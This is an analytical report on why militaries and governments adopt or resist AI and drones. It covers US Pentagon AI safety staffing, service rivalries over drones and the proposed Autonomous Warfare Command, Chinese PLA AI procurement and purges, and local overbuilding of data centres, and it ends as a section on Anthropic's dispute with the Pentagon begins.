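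The order cannot explain the earlier failings. The council stopped meeting in late 2024, before Hegseth took office, and resumed in August 2025, months into his tenure. GAO conducted its survey between June and August 2025, also before the strategy. An institutional interest in deployment could explain these failings, but so could a shortage of staff. CDAO officials told GAO that the division had been too busy to organise the meetings because of other work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on AI risks. Those are also safety tasks, and a staff of three could easily let one safety task displace another without any pressure from colleagues who wanted to deploy faster.

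The empty posts remain harder to explain. Hegseth froze most civilian hiring across the department in February 2025, but that order concerned staff numbers and was unrelated to AI safety. It would help to know how many of the ten posts were filled just before the freeze. If eight were filled, the freeze and the reorganisation probably caused most of the vacancies. If only three were, the office had left most of the posts empty for a year or more while it was free to hire.

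The safety staff can also be compared with the office's software deployment teams. If seven in ten posts on those teams are also empty, the safety staff have suffered from a general shortage, but if those teams are almost fully staffed, someone chose where to put people. The Barrier Removal Board's records could also help by showing who asked to waive tests and whether the AI office did so more often for its own products than for other people's.

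Under this report's definition of the national goal, an office that follows the January strategy is mostly doing what its lawful superiors want. Czyz described the 2021 tenets as a memo that falls short of a formal department instruction, and a secretary can generally replace one memo with another. Hegseth told the AI office to bring all its existing guidance into line with his. Congress could protect some of the tenets by putting them into law, because the board that grants waivers can waive only non-statutory rules.

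But by tying funding to usage, the order may also give people who run popular systems a stronger reason to defend fast deployment, even under a secretary who prefers reliability. The vacancies may provide an earlier test. Filling the seven posts would cost perhaps $1.5 million a year in salaries, very little for an office whose War Data Platform has an $821 million task order. The department has agreed that it needs to address the shortage, and the reorganisation officials cited for not hiring should eventually end. If the posts are still empty a year after that, while the deployment teams are fully staffed and no order prevents hiring, it will be much harder to blame anyone outside the office.

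## Drones, the armed services and the Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon's AI office mostly supplies software to people who keep their jobs, whereas a drone can take over a job, sometimes the one in which a service's top generals made their careers. Critics of the armed services often claim that the services resist machines that threaten their central roles and welcome machines that extend them. If so, an air force led by fighter pilots should be slow to buy drones that replace fighters and quick to buy drones that escort them.

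This claim is easy to misuse, because an analyst can label any drone an extension or a threat after seeing whether the service likes it. Identifying beforehand which jobs lead to high command can reduce this risk. In the US Air Force and in naval aviation, those jobs have mostly involved flying combat aircraft.

### The Air Force and its drone crews

By 2008, American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan wanted far more video from Predator drones than the Air Force was supplying. That April, Robert Gates, then the secretary of defense, told officers at the Air War College that getting more surveillance aircraft to the wars had been "like pulling teeth". He recalled that when he ran the CIA in 1992, the Air Force had refused to share the cost of an aircraft without a pilot. Gates set up his own task force to find more drones and crews. In June he removed the Air Force's civilian head and its top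 general. The official reason was the service's careless handling of nuclear weapons, which was serious enough to explain the dismissals, but both men had also quarrelled with him over priorities. Norton Schwartz, the new chief, was the first without a background in fighters or bombers. Under him, the service began to train drone pilots who had never flown an ordinary military aircraft.

The Air Force's treatment of its drone crews is better evidence of its preferences than the number of drones it bought. At first it mostly borrowed pilots from other aircraft for tours of a few years, and many of them saw the posting as an interruption. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office found that drone pilots had done worse than the average officer at 20 of 24 promotion boards since 2006. If Rosen is right about promotion paths, ambitious officers had good reason to avoid drones. Air Force officials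 said instead that commanders who had to give up pilots for drones had sent their weaker ones. That would clear the promotion boards of bias, but it also suggests that the commanders cared more about squadrons flying other aircraft.

An explanation unrelated to the service's interests is that demand grew faster than anyone could have met it. Only one company built the Predator, and keeping a single drone over a city all day took several aircraft, several crews and a lot of satellite capacity. The Air Force was already adding patrols when Gates spoke. It also had to prepare for wars against countries with effective air defences, where a Predator would not last long. The Air Force and Gates disagreed reasonably about strategy, although Gates had the authority to settle the matter.

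However, the Air Force caused some of the pilot shortage itself. It insisted that trained officers fly the Predator, which they landed by hand. The Army let enlisted soldiers operate a closely related drone, also armed, that landed automatically. The Air Force's attachment to piloting probably kept it from copying the Army sooner.

### The Navy's strike drone becomes a tanker

In July 2013 the X-47B, an experimental uncrewed jet, landed on an American aircraft carrier. The Navy planned to follow it with a carrier-based drone for surveillance and strike, but officials argued for years about whether to build a stealthy bomber or a cheaper scout. In its February 2016 budget request, the Navy replaced the project with a drone that refuels other aircraft in flight, now called the MQ-25 Stingray.

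This fits the claim very closely, because a strike drone would have competed with crewed fighters for money and deck space, while a tanker lets those fighters fly further. John McCain, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, had pressed for a long-range strike drone because Chinese missiles might force carriers to stay far from their targets.

But the Navy did need a tanker. Between 20 and 30 per cent of Super Hornet fighter flights were spent refuelling other Super Hornets. If 25 of every 100 flights carry fuel for the other 75, a drone that takes over the refuelling frees enough aircraft for a third more combat flights. A tanker is also easier to build, since it doesn't need stealth or a way of choosing targets, and it gives deck crews practice with a large drone before they try anything harder. The change also came out of a review by the defense secretary's office, so it was not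 purely the Navy's choice.

Here the ordinary explanation seems at least as good as the institutional one. Ten years later, the Navy is still working to bring even the simple aircraft, the MQ-25 tanker, into service, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress*. The Navy's next choice would be more informative, because the argument for starting with something simple no longer applies now that the tanker is nearly ready and the deck crews are trained. So far, the Navy and the Air Force are developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft, semi-autonomous drones that will fly alongside crewed fighters.

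### The Army's Shadow

If services welcome machines that make their central roles look important, we would expect them to sometimes welcome bad ones. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, describes what looks like an example.

In Iraq in 2006, an Army task force paired drones with Apache attack helicopters. The brigade's commander said missions succeeded up to 95 per cent of the time when the two worked together, and 80 per cent when either worked alone. From 2014 the Army tried to make such pairs permanent with the RQ-7 Shadow, a drone that infantry brigades had used for reconnaissance. The Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in wind and rain that an Apache could handle. Apache crews were also too busy to manage it. A former operator told Steckler that the infantry had considered the Shadow a "valued asset", but the aviators saw it as "just a liability".

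Units began to leave their Shadow drones at home when they went to war. The Army nevertheless continued the pairing until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. It published papers praising the pairing months after announcing that it would end.

The Shadow's technical faults explain why the pairing failed, but not why it lasted so long. In 2016 Major General Michael Lundy, who ran the Army's aviation centre, was unusually plain about the trade-off when he dismissed the idea of buying many more drones: "You get too big and you start taking away from manned platforms." But he was speaking under budget pressure, and helicopters may have been the better purchase at the time. Steckler attributes much of the persistence to a culture that rewards officers for carrying on and reporting success, which is closer to Allison's routines than to a defence of pilots' jobs. His own squadron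 won an award in 2021, partly for its commitment to the pairing.

The services do not always resist drones. The Air Force has tried for over a decade to retire the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, and spend the money on one that can better withstand jamming, but Congress's appropriations committees have repeatedly stopped it. The services seem to accept drones fairly readily as helpers for existing aircraft, but to be much slower to reorganise around them.

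### Thousands promised, hundreds delivered

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, a plan to give the armed services several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline in August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds, according to Steckler. Most were Switchblades, small flying bombs that cost roughly $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000.

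Hicks had wanted to avoid creating "new bureaucracy", so Replicator used the services' money instead of its own budget line. Two officials who worked on it told Steckler that this gave the services power over the programme. The services made the team use existing contracts, and a committee of their officers chose the aircraft. One office was then responsible for the Switchblade aircraft and another for its munition.

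All this looks like the services protecting their control, but the choice of weapon has another good explanation. The Switchblade was already in production, and only a weapon in production could have arrived in large numbers within two years. American factories were also weak. Hicks, a political leader, decided to rely on the services' money, so part of the fault lay in her design of the programme.

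The Pentagon asked for about $54 billion in fiscal 2027 for Replicator's successor, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon’s New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026). That is about 240 times the previous figure of roughly $226 million. With other spending on drones and defences against them, the total came to nearly $74 billion. The Pentagon had placed the group under Special Operations Command, which can buy equipment quickly and works across the services.

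Nearly all of the new money depends on a reconciliation bill, a budget bill that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. The size of the request fits Niskanen's theory that an agency's first budget is its best chance to make a large take-it-or-leave-it offer. But the political leadership made the request publicly, after two wars had shown that drones matter. A group that had spent $226 million could hardly have forced a request this large on an unwilling secretary.

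### Which barriers are institutional?

Steckler's study, published in August 2026, describes eight barriers to the military's use of AI, using drones as his main example. He groups the barriers by where they arise rather than by who gains from them, so the causes in the last column of this table are this report's interpretation.

| Barrier | Example in Steckler's study | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
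| Technical problems | The best detection models small enough for a drone perform about 30 per cent worse than laboratory versions | Technical |
| Cultural inertia | The Army kept pairing Shadows with Apaches | Institutional interest and routine |
| Bureaucratic processes | Two offices managed different parts of the Switchblade | Jurisdiction and routine |
| Political obstacles | Congress would not let the Air Force retire the Global Hawk | Legislators' doubts or interests |
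| Industrial challenges | Chinese drones make up 90 per cent of the US commercial market | Industrial |
| Testing and evaluation | The Navy's Fire Scout drone first flew in 2013, the year after its contract, but was not cleared for operations until 2019 | Mostly technical |
| Integration | A warship's captain delayed an AI update during fighting with the Houthis in 2024 | Lack of training and doctrine |
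| Oversight | Pilots waited five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan later | Law and orders |

Only two or three of the eight barriers mainly concern the interests of military organisations, but those interests may still be a major cause, because the barriers differ greatly in size and affect each other. For example, a service that does not want small drones will not order many, and without orders nobody will build a factory to make them.

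The causes are easier to separate in Steckler's discussion of a major war. If a war with China began tomorrow, he expects political and bureaucratic obstacles to fall quickly and cultural ones to follow, but factories, batteries and rare earth minerals would still be missing. As Posen would predict, institutional barriers should give way when protecting an interest becomes too harmful, but a shortage of motors would remain. In Ukraine, senior leaders at first resisted small piloted drones because they seemed crude, then accepted them when the alternative was losing more ground. Ukraine also cut its approval time for unmanned systems, which had been one to two years, to as little as two weeks.

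It could do this partly because it buys Chinese parts and pays its workers about a tenth of American wages. One manufacturer told Steckler that building drones in the United States was "literally 100 times more expensive", because American weapons cannot use Chinese components. Reforming the services would not remove this cost difference.

But the industrial explanation can become an excuse. SpektreWorks, an American firm with perhaps as few as fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025 for LUCAS, an attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed. US forces were using it in combat less than a year later. It is unclear whether the firm could make tens of thousands, but Replicator had promised only thousands.

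"Culture" is the weakest of Steckler's categories for this purpose because it groups together pilots who fear for their jobs, officers who trust helicopters more, and units that repeat what they did last year. Better evidence about the drones would persuade the honest sceptics, but probably not officers defending their careers.

### A command with the powers of a service

The Pentagon began to take drones away from the services in the summer of 2026. Hegseth signed a memo at the end of June creating a single manager for unmanned systems who reports to the deputy secretary, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth creates autonomy czar to manage almost all drone efforts* (2026). Of these systems, the manager took over all ground vehicles, the smaller aircraft and nearly all surface vessels. The Autonomous Warfare Group became a deputy office, although its staff and posts stayed where they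 were.

The services kept the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, and the Navy kept its medium-sized surface drone. The Navy also kept the MQ-25 and the MQ-4C Triton, a surveillance drone, according to Newsinfo's *В США затеяли перестройку военных сил*, a Russian-language account. The services therefore lost most of the cheap drones and kept several of the expensive ones that work most closely with their ships and crewed aircraft. This could easily be the result of bargaining, as in Allison's Model III. A sensible planner might also have divided the drones this way, because a drone that has to fly in formation with an F-35 should probably belong to the service that flies the F-35.

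On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, AUTOWARCOM, under a four-star officer. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) reports that it would be the military's 12th combatant command, with a target date of 1 October 2027. In April Hegseth had spoken only of a sub-unified command, which would have answered to an existing combatant command. The idea of a four-star command came from the Senate, whose Armed Services Committee put it in its version of the annual defence policy bill in June, according to *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026). That counts against the idea that drone officials invented the command to promote themselves.

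Combatant commands normally use forces that the services recruit, train and equip. AUTOWARCOM would also have "service-like authorities", or some control over people, money and purchases, which require legislation from Congress. Each service would also set up its own organisation within AUTOWARCOM, called a component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

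Until the command exists, the manager for unmanned systems will run an interim effort called Project Agincourt. According to MeriTalk, its leaders are Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL, and Owen West, the director of the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon. They are supposed to bring operators and entrepreneurs together and let units closer to the front decide what to buy.

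Hegseth also announced Project Meridian, a study of future warfare led by Elon Musk of SpaceX, Palmer Luckey of the weapons company Anduril, and Newt Gingrich, a former speaker of the House. They are to identify gaps in the military's capabilities and propose solutions by 28 January 2027. Anduril builds one of the two Collaborative Combat Aircraft, so Luckey has a commercial interest in some of the possible solutions. This interest is private rather than institutional, and it cannot explain the decision to create the command, which came first, but it could affect what the command buys. Technical experts often work for companies that sell to the government, so it makes sense to ask their advice, but this does not justify putting them in charge of the study.

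### Breaking resistance or adding a claimant

Hegseth argues that the command is needed because civilian leaders come and go. They can supply urgency, he said, but "lasting change must be anchored in military command structures". Replicator depended on the services for both money and decisions, which suggests that he is right that some independent power is needed. The services will also phase in new occupational specialties for autonomy. If that career path had existed in 2008, a good Predator pilot could have hoped for high command.

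The opposing argument is that a permanent command will favour drones whether or not they are the best option. Its general would have a staff, a budget and a reason to defend both, and so would the heads of the component commands. The Army is also creating its own drone command, according to Newsinfo. Lawyers who advise defence contractors write in Inside Government Contracts that a lasting command would create a "durable organizational home" for requirements and sustained demand, and that the 2027 request might therefore be more than a one-time spike.

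Both arguments depend on the command being hard to abolish. The permanence that would protect it from a secretary who dislikes drones would also protect it if some of its drones turned out not to work. Special Operations Command, the closest precedent, supports both arguments. Congress ordered its creation in 1986, over the objections of Pentagon leaders, because the services had neglected special forces. Congress also gave it its own budget line, and the neglect ended. The command's budget roughly quadrupled in the decade after 2001, although the wars of that decade explain much of the growth.

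Centralisation may not even be faster. Steckler points out that one office has managed the F-35 for three services since 2001, with more than a decade of delays and $250 billion in extra costs. Mark Cancian of CSIS, whom Newsinfo cites, expects friction with the services and doubts that one structure suits them all. Drones range from a $500 quadcopter to the $150 million Triton, and a command expert in one may know little about the other.

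The case for an independent buyer of small, cheap drones seems strong, because no service has built its identity around them. The case for a full combatant command is weaker, because the manager for unmanned systems has had these programmes only since the summer and nobody yet knows whether that smaller reform would have been enough. Congress could find out by delaying the command for a year or two, though this would also give the services time to recover what they lost. If Congress does create the command, it could require the commander to compare each large drone purchase with the best crewed alternative, and require someone outside the command to check the comparison.

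Public opposition from the services has been hard to find. Their civilian secretaries discussed the command with Hegseth in October, but they are political appointees, so those talks are weak evidence of what admirals and generals think. A Pentagon spokesman said the services would keep key roles in building forces and running programmes, according to Newsinfo. The quality of the officers the services send to their component commands will be better evidence of their views.

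Congress has been less accommodating. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that the start-up money was also supposed to come from the reconciliation bill. Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said that a $350 billion defence version "is not going to happen" and suggested about $100 billion (*HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill ‘Not Going To Happen’*, Defense Daily). If every item shrank in proportion, the Autonomous Warfare Group would get around $15 billion, still nearly 70 times its earlier budget. Senate appropriators moved nearly $69 billion of the requested items into the regular defence bill, but by December the reconciliation bill seemed unable to advance.

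The Pentagon is still planning for the command. On 3 December it published a memo of milestones, which include choosing a leader for the president to nominate by early January and working with Congress on the legislation that month. Rogers had already cast doubt on the effort, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. He is also giving up his party's top seat on the committee, and Democrats won both chambers in November. If the current Congress does not approve the command, Hegseth will have to persuade new committee chairs, many of whose colleagues have shipyards or aircraft factories in their districts.

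## China: the army, the party and local governments

Hegseth needs Congress to approve his new command, whereas in April 2024 China's leader, Xi Jinping, abolished one branch of the armed forces and replaced it with three others without any public debate. An army that its leader can reorganise so easily might seem unable to pursue goals of its own.

The Communist Party, rather than the government, controls the People's Liberation Army (PLA) through the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. In civilian AI, the central government sets the priorities, but provinces and cities supply much of the money. The party's leaders want to stay in power, officers want budgets and autonomy, and local officials want promotion. Outsiders often describe these groups as a single "China" pursuing a strategy, as in Allison's Model I.

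### Intelligentised warfare and military-civil fusion

Chinese doctrine divides military modernisation into three overlapping phases. Mechanisation gives the forces engines and armour, and informatisation connects them through sensors and networks. In the third phase, intelligentisation, AI takes over more of the work done by people. In an informatised force, for example, an analyst finds a destroyer in satellite images, which are sent to a missile battery. In an intelligentised force, software would find the ship, predict its course and suggest which battery should fire.

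Xi told the PLA in 2017 to speed up this third phase. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, describes its definitions as purposefully vague, and CSBA's *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* says the PLA has adopted neither a definition nor a formal plan. A goal this vague is easy to cite when asking for money. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) describes a search of Chinese military contracts for 14 terms such as "intelligent" and "autonomous". Researchers found 523 contracts and excluded 180, including some for "intelligent" welding systems with no clear connection to AI. Many of the 180 were false matches, such as military education contracts that matched "learning", so they are not evidence that anyone used the terms to make a request more attractive.

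Military-civil fusion is the policy of getting civilian firms and universities to supply the army and of moving technology between the civilian and military sectors. Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, introduced it in 2007. Officials now use the phrase less in public, but McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, see no change in its aims. The policy threatens the state-owned arms groups, which used to have the market for major weapons to themselves. If these groups can protect their position, newcomers should win little of value.

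### What the procurement records show

The 2021 study drew on 66,207 procurement notices from April to November 2020. These included 18,354 public equipment awards, of which 343 (1.9 per cent) concerned AI or autonomy. The AI and autonomy awards with a listed price averaged $240,000. CSET concluded that the PLA probably spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, which is about 1.9 per cent of an equipment budget of $86 billion. This minimum is unreliable because the 1.9 per cent is a share of the number of contracts rather than of the money spent, and one warship costs as much as thousands of software contracts.

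The armed services awarded 188 of the AI contracts. State-owned arms companies and military research bodies awarded most of the rest.

| Service | AI contracts | AI share of its public equipment contracts | All its public equipment contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground Force | 58 | 8.5% | 682 |
| Rocket Force | 4 | 5.8% | 69 |
| Air Force | 10 | 5.0% | 199 |
| Navy | 51 | 4.6% | 1,102 |
| Strategic Support Force | 65 | 3.9% | 1,674 |

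The Air Force and Rocket Force bought little of anything publicly, so their few public AI purchases are weak evidence that they lacked interest in AI. The services' purchases followed their missions, with the Strategic Support Force leaning towards information warfare and the Ground Force towards maintenance and logistics. An ordinary division of labour would also produce this pattern. The records contain no sign of disputes like those between the American services, but purchase notices are unlikely to mention them.

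For the 2025 study, McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024 and examined the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts. Nearly three-quarters of these were firms that reported no state ownership. Such firms won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions. They succeeded in 61 per cent of their recorded bids, compared with 63 per cent for state-owned companies. However, the notices list only the three most competitive bids, so lower-ranked bids are not counted. Some of the firms probably also have undisclosed state ties.

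The state-owned companies still received about 63 per cent of the disclosed contract value. Their contracts averaged $747,340, compared with $170,048 for the newcomers. They may have kept the large contracts and let others compete for the small ones, or they may be the only bidders that can build a large radar network. The notices cannot show which explanation is right.

Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, in *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), read thousands of the PLA's requests for proposals from the same two years and found that it wanted AI for every domain of warfare. Many requests set short timelines for cheap trials, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. A small trial is easier to abandon than a large programme with its own staff, so this approach may keep institutional interests weak, but it could also leave units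 with incompatible tools.

All three studies rely on what the army chooses to publish. About a quarter of the 2020 notices were classified, and the army probably never publishes its most expensive projects. The 2023 and 2024 contracts with listed prices total $535.5 million, while China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its military. Outsiders can therefore describe the PLA's small AI purchases fairly well but know very little about its large ones.

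### The end of the Strategic Support Force

Xi created the Strategic Support Force at the end of 2015 to bring space, cyber and electronic warfare together. In 2024 he replaced it with an Aerospace Force, a Cyberspace Force and an Information Support Force, which runs the army's networks. The space and cyber parts had largely worked separately, so the headquarters above them added little, which may explain the change. But the change also removed a powerful service commander and put the networks directly under Xi's commission. The public evidence does not show which of these reasons mattered more.

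Public AI purchasing did not visibly slow after the break-up of the service that had awarded the most public AI contracts in 2020. McFaul's team counted 1,249 AI-related awards from May to December 2024, just after the break-up, up 20 per cent from 1,039 in the same months of 2023. The disclosed value rose by 12.5 per cent. However, many of the 2024 awards probably began under the old service.

### The procurement purges

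The purges started in the summer of 2023 with the commanders of the Rocket Force, which controls China's land-based nuclear missiles. They spread to the officers who buy equipment and to two former defence ministers, according to Fakti's *Purge in Beijing! China removes two of its top generals*, which relays Reuters. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the most senior officer in uniform, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. In August both lost their seats on the state's military commission. That left Xi and one other active member out of seven, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026).

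The purges have also reached the bodies closest to military AI. Officers who lost their seats in the legislature in February included a former head of the Information Support Force, according to IBC World News' *Chinese Military Purges Raise Concerns Over Leadership Stability* (2026). *China removes 6 generals from legislature amid ongoing anti-corruption drive* (Zhang, 2026) reports that six more generals lost theirs in June. Zee News, an Indian broadcaster, names the six, who include Zhang Minghua, a former commander of the Cyberspace Force, and Xu Xueqiang, head of the Equipment Development Department, which oversees weapons development and purchasing.

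Zhang Youxia became that department's first head in 2016. Li Shangfu, one of the purged defence ministers, succeeded him, and Xu followed Li. Trouble under three successive heads suggests that the post itself is part of the problem. Its holder awards enormous contracts in secret, and few people can check the prices. This could explain bribery, but not why the army would want one kind of weapon over another. The three may also have fallen because of their ties to each other. Zee News cites a Wall Street Journal report that linked Zhang's fall to his promotion of Li. The legislature gave no reason for removing Xu.

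The party's interest in controlling the army is easier to see. The army's newspaper accused Zhang and Liu of undermining the system that gives Xi the final say over the military, according to The Irish Times' *Top Chinese general investigated for corruption amid escalation of military purge* (2026). They were the commission's last two generals with combat experience, and Xi wants significant progress on modernisation by 2027. He apparently valued control more than their experience. He may instead have thought corruption was harming the army more than losing them would.

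Some evidence suggests that the purges disrupted arms buying in general. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that tracks the arms trade, found that the arms revenues of China's largest weapons companies fell by 10 per cent in 2024, and linked the fall to contracts postponed or cancelled after corruption allegations. Revenue at Norinco, one of the main winners of AI contracts, fell by 31 per cent. Public AI awards rose in the same year, perhaps because they were too small to attract investigators, but they might have risen faster without the purges. McFaul's data end before the largest purges. No public source identifies an AI project that the purges stopped, though the army would be unlikely to announce one.

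The investigations are continuing, and in August 2026 the military asked the public for tips about Rocket Force procurement. An officer who may have to defend a purchase years later has good reason to choose an established state supplier over a start-up, even if the start-up's software is better. If officers are doing this, newcomers should have won a smaller share of AI contracts in 2025 and 2026.

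### Criticism in military journals

Bresnick's 2024 review covered 130 articles on military AI published in Chinese journals between 2020 and 2022, 59 of which discussed obstacles. People at the PLA or its academies wrote 20 of these, people in the arms industry 16, and academics at other universities 12. They complained that the services struggled to share data, that testing was weak, and that engineers were developing systems in "scattered and chaotic conditions" without common standards. Some also worried that China had no recent combat data because it had not fought a war in over four decades. *Overtaking on the Curve?* (Lee, 2023) found that most observers were similarly doubtful that the PLA was close to revolutionary uses of AI.

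Military services that do not share data may be protecting their jurisdiction, as the Soviet ministries did, but routine can have the same effect. Writers at a naval academy admitted that some military data exists only on paper. American forces also have trouble managing their data. The articles describe the disorder but do not establish who benefits from it. Naming a commander who benefits would be much riskier for an officer than describing the disorder.

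Censorship makes the army's problems look smaller than they are. To allow for this, Bresnick treated recommendations as evidence of weaknesses, so an article that urges the army to create standard test data suggests that it has none. Other authors had reasons to exaggerate the problems. The vice-chairman of a sensor industry alliance wrote that Chinese sensors were well behind the best foreign ones and called for state funding for companies that make them. He may well be right, but his industry would benefit from the funding. Most of the specialists thought the United States was ahead in military AI, while American officials often warn that China is overtaking them. Enthusiasts in each country can use the other's perceived lead to justify a bigger budget. The most credible complaints are probably those about mundane problems, such as a naval academy keeping its records on paper, because the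 people who report them have little to gain.

The party's need for control may also limit what the army can do with AI. In *China Bets Big on Military AI*, Bresnick raises the possibility that centralised decision-making could make decision aids less useful. Software that recommends a target in ten seconds saves little time if the commander must then wait an hour for permission. This is plausible, but tight control over targets can also prevent an accidental war.

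### Why local officials copy national priorities

Chinese provincial and city leaders owe their posts to party superiors rather than voters, and they often move on after three or four years. A new data centre can open and add to investment figures within that time, but low demand for it may become obvious only after the leader who backed it has left.

Suppose demand would fill ten AI data centres and thirty provinces each build one. Two-thirds of the capacity will be idle. A governor may foresee this and still build, because otherwise he would have no project to report and would stand out as the one who ignored a national priority. If his centre fails, so will many others, and nobody will single him out, whereas he alone would be blamed if he backed a local speciality and it failed. He has even less to fear if he expects his superiors to cover the losses (a soft budget constraint). The country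 would therefore have too many data centres even if all thirty governors were honest and competent.

The evidence that promotion works like this is mixed. In 2005, Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou found that faster growth made promotion more likely for provincial leaders between 1979 and 1995. Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu found in 2012 that growth did not explain who rose within the party's Central Committee, where factional ties mattered more. Pierre Landry, Xiaobo Lü and Haiyan Duan partly reconciled these results in 2018 by finding that economic performance mattered most at the lower levels of government. If so, mayors and county leaders should have the strongest reason to copy. None of these studies measured whether building a data centre helps an official's career.

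### Data centres without customers

After ChatGPT's release, local governments and companies announced more than 500 data centre projects in 2023 and 2024, according to a March 2025 report in MIT Technology Review. Reuters counted 2.4 billion yuan of government spending on data centres in 2023 and 24.7 billion in 2024. The MIT Technology Review report cited Chinese press claims that up to 80 per cent of the new computing capacity was unused, and Reuters reported in July 2025 that many centres were running at only 20 to 30 per cent of capacity. Nobody has published an audited national figure. Demand for AI has grown a great deal since then, so some of the empty centres may have filled up.

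Local governments that built too much computing capacity were partly following orders. In October 2023 the central government set a target of 300 exaflops of national computing power by 2025, or 300 billion billion calculations a second. This was the wrong measure because it counted installed machines, which a province could supply whether or not anyone used them.

Genuine uncertainty was also important. In 2023 many people expected hundreds of firms to train large models of their own, but most firms soon found it cheaper to use someone else's. A remote data centre may be suitable for training but respond too slowly for chatbot users in Shanghai. American export controls also made good chips scarce, and some centres had mixtures of chips that were hard to use together. These problems explain why a sensible investor might have lost money, but not why so many cities with little AI industry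 made the same investment.

In July 2025 Xi publicly asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. He also criticised officials who make rash promises and leave the consequences to others, behaviour that the promotion theory predicts almost exactly. Beijing had already begun to require new projects to meet conditions on their use, and Reuters counted more than 100 cancellations in the 18 months to July 2025, compared with 11 in 2023. If local interests had been strong enough to defy Beijing, we would expect fewer cancellations. But building had not stopped, as Reuters also counted another 12.4 billion yuan of government spending in 2025 by that July.

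### State investment funds

Local governments also invest in AI through guidance funds, which combine public and private money to buy shares in favoured industries. By early 2020 officials had created 1,741 of them with a combined target of about 11 trillion yuan, but had raised less than half of that, according to another CSET study, by Ngor Luong and colleagues.

Local governments' backing for chips, which AI needs, led to one of the worst failures. In 2017 a district of Wuhan backed HSMC, a new chipmaker that planned to spend 128 billion yuan. Its founders had no experience of making chips, and its factory never produced any. Lack of skill explains much of this failure, because the district could not judge the founders, but its ambition to have an advanced chip factory fits the promotion theory better.

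In 2021 CSET described the national semiconductor funds as rife with corruption. A year later investigators detained several executives connected with the largest, known as the Big Fund. Bribery enriches individuals, so it is not evidence that a fund had interests of its own. The Big Fund also invested in SMIC and YMTC, which became China's leading makers of processor and memory chips respectively, so corruption did not prevent it from backing capable companies.

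Hefei, the capital of Anhui province, is the usual example of successful local investment. Its government helped to found the memory-chip maker CXMT in 2016, when many people doubted that China could compete in that market. CXMT became the country's largest producer of DRAM, the working memory that AI servers need in large quantities. One city's success could be luck, but there is broader evidence. In a 2024 study of government and private venture capital in Chinese AI, Martin Beraja and colleagues found that government funds chose firms that looked weaker at the time of investment but later grew faster than those with private backing. Public money may have caused some of that growth, or these firms may have found it easier to win government contracts.

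In January 2025 the central government told local governments not to create investment funds merely to attract companies to their area, and not to judge a fund by the loss of a single investment. Both instructions make sense, but a fund manager can use the second to excuse a failed investment that was made only to attract a company.

Private firms have developed many of China's best-known AI models. DeepSeek, whose R1 model attracted worldwide attention in January 2025, relied on money from a hedge fund rather than a guidance fund. Alibaba had its own cloud business, and the start-up Moonshot raised most of its money from private investors, but Zhipu, another leading developer, took money from several local governments. Idle data centres have not prevented China from producing strong models, but they were wasteful, and a country with less money might have found the waste harder to absorb.

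### Three interests in one drone maker

The party's own interest is hard to identify with the four questions because the party sets the national goal. A programme that helps the party stay in power is doing what its lawful superiors want. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja et al., 2023) found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition software after unrest and that these purchases reduced later protests. This is good evidence that the party benefits from AI, but the police who bought the software were serving their superiors' goal. The party's interest becomes visible only when it conflicts with another goal the party has announced, as may have happened when Xi removed his most experienced generals.

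The interests of the army and local officials are also hard to separate when everyone gains. A former designer at AVIC, the state aircraft group, founded the drone company Sichuan Tengden in 2016. The governments of Fujian and Guangxi invested in the company, which sold the Rocket Force the TB-001, an armed drone that has flown missions around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul's team describe the sale as one of the first known cases of a firm outside the state sector supplying the PLA with a complete weapon.

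For the party, the sale showed that military-civil fusion could work. The Rocket Force got its own reconnaissance aircraft, which helps it find targets and makes it less dependent on the Air Force. Fujian and Guangxi are far from Tengden's home in Sichuan, but local governments often invest in a firm on condition that it builds a factory in their area, and a factory helps an official's record.

These interests would conflict if AVIC offered the Rocket Force a better drone at a lower price. The Rocket Force would have reason to switch, while Fujian and Guangxi would want it to stay with Tengden. The party's leaders would have to decide whether supporting a new competitor to AVIC was worth the extra cost. Whatever they decided, the public might see only an award notice naming the winner.

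## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude AI models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then excluded the company from defence work. Rejected suppliers can sue in the United States, and Anthropic did so in 2026. The lawsuits made public many of the emails and memos behind the decision. Less is known about such decisions in China, where award notices seldom explain why the army preferred one supplier to another.

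### From contract to ultimatum

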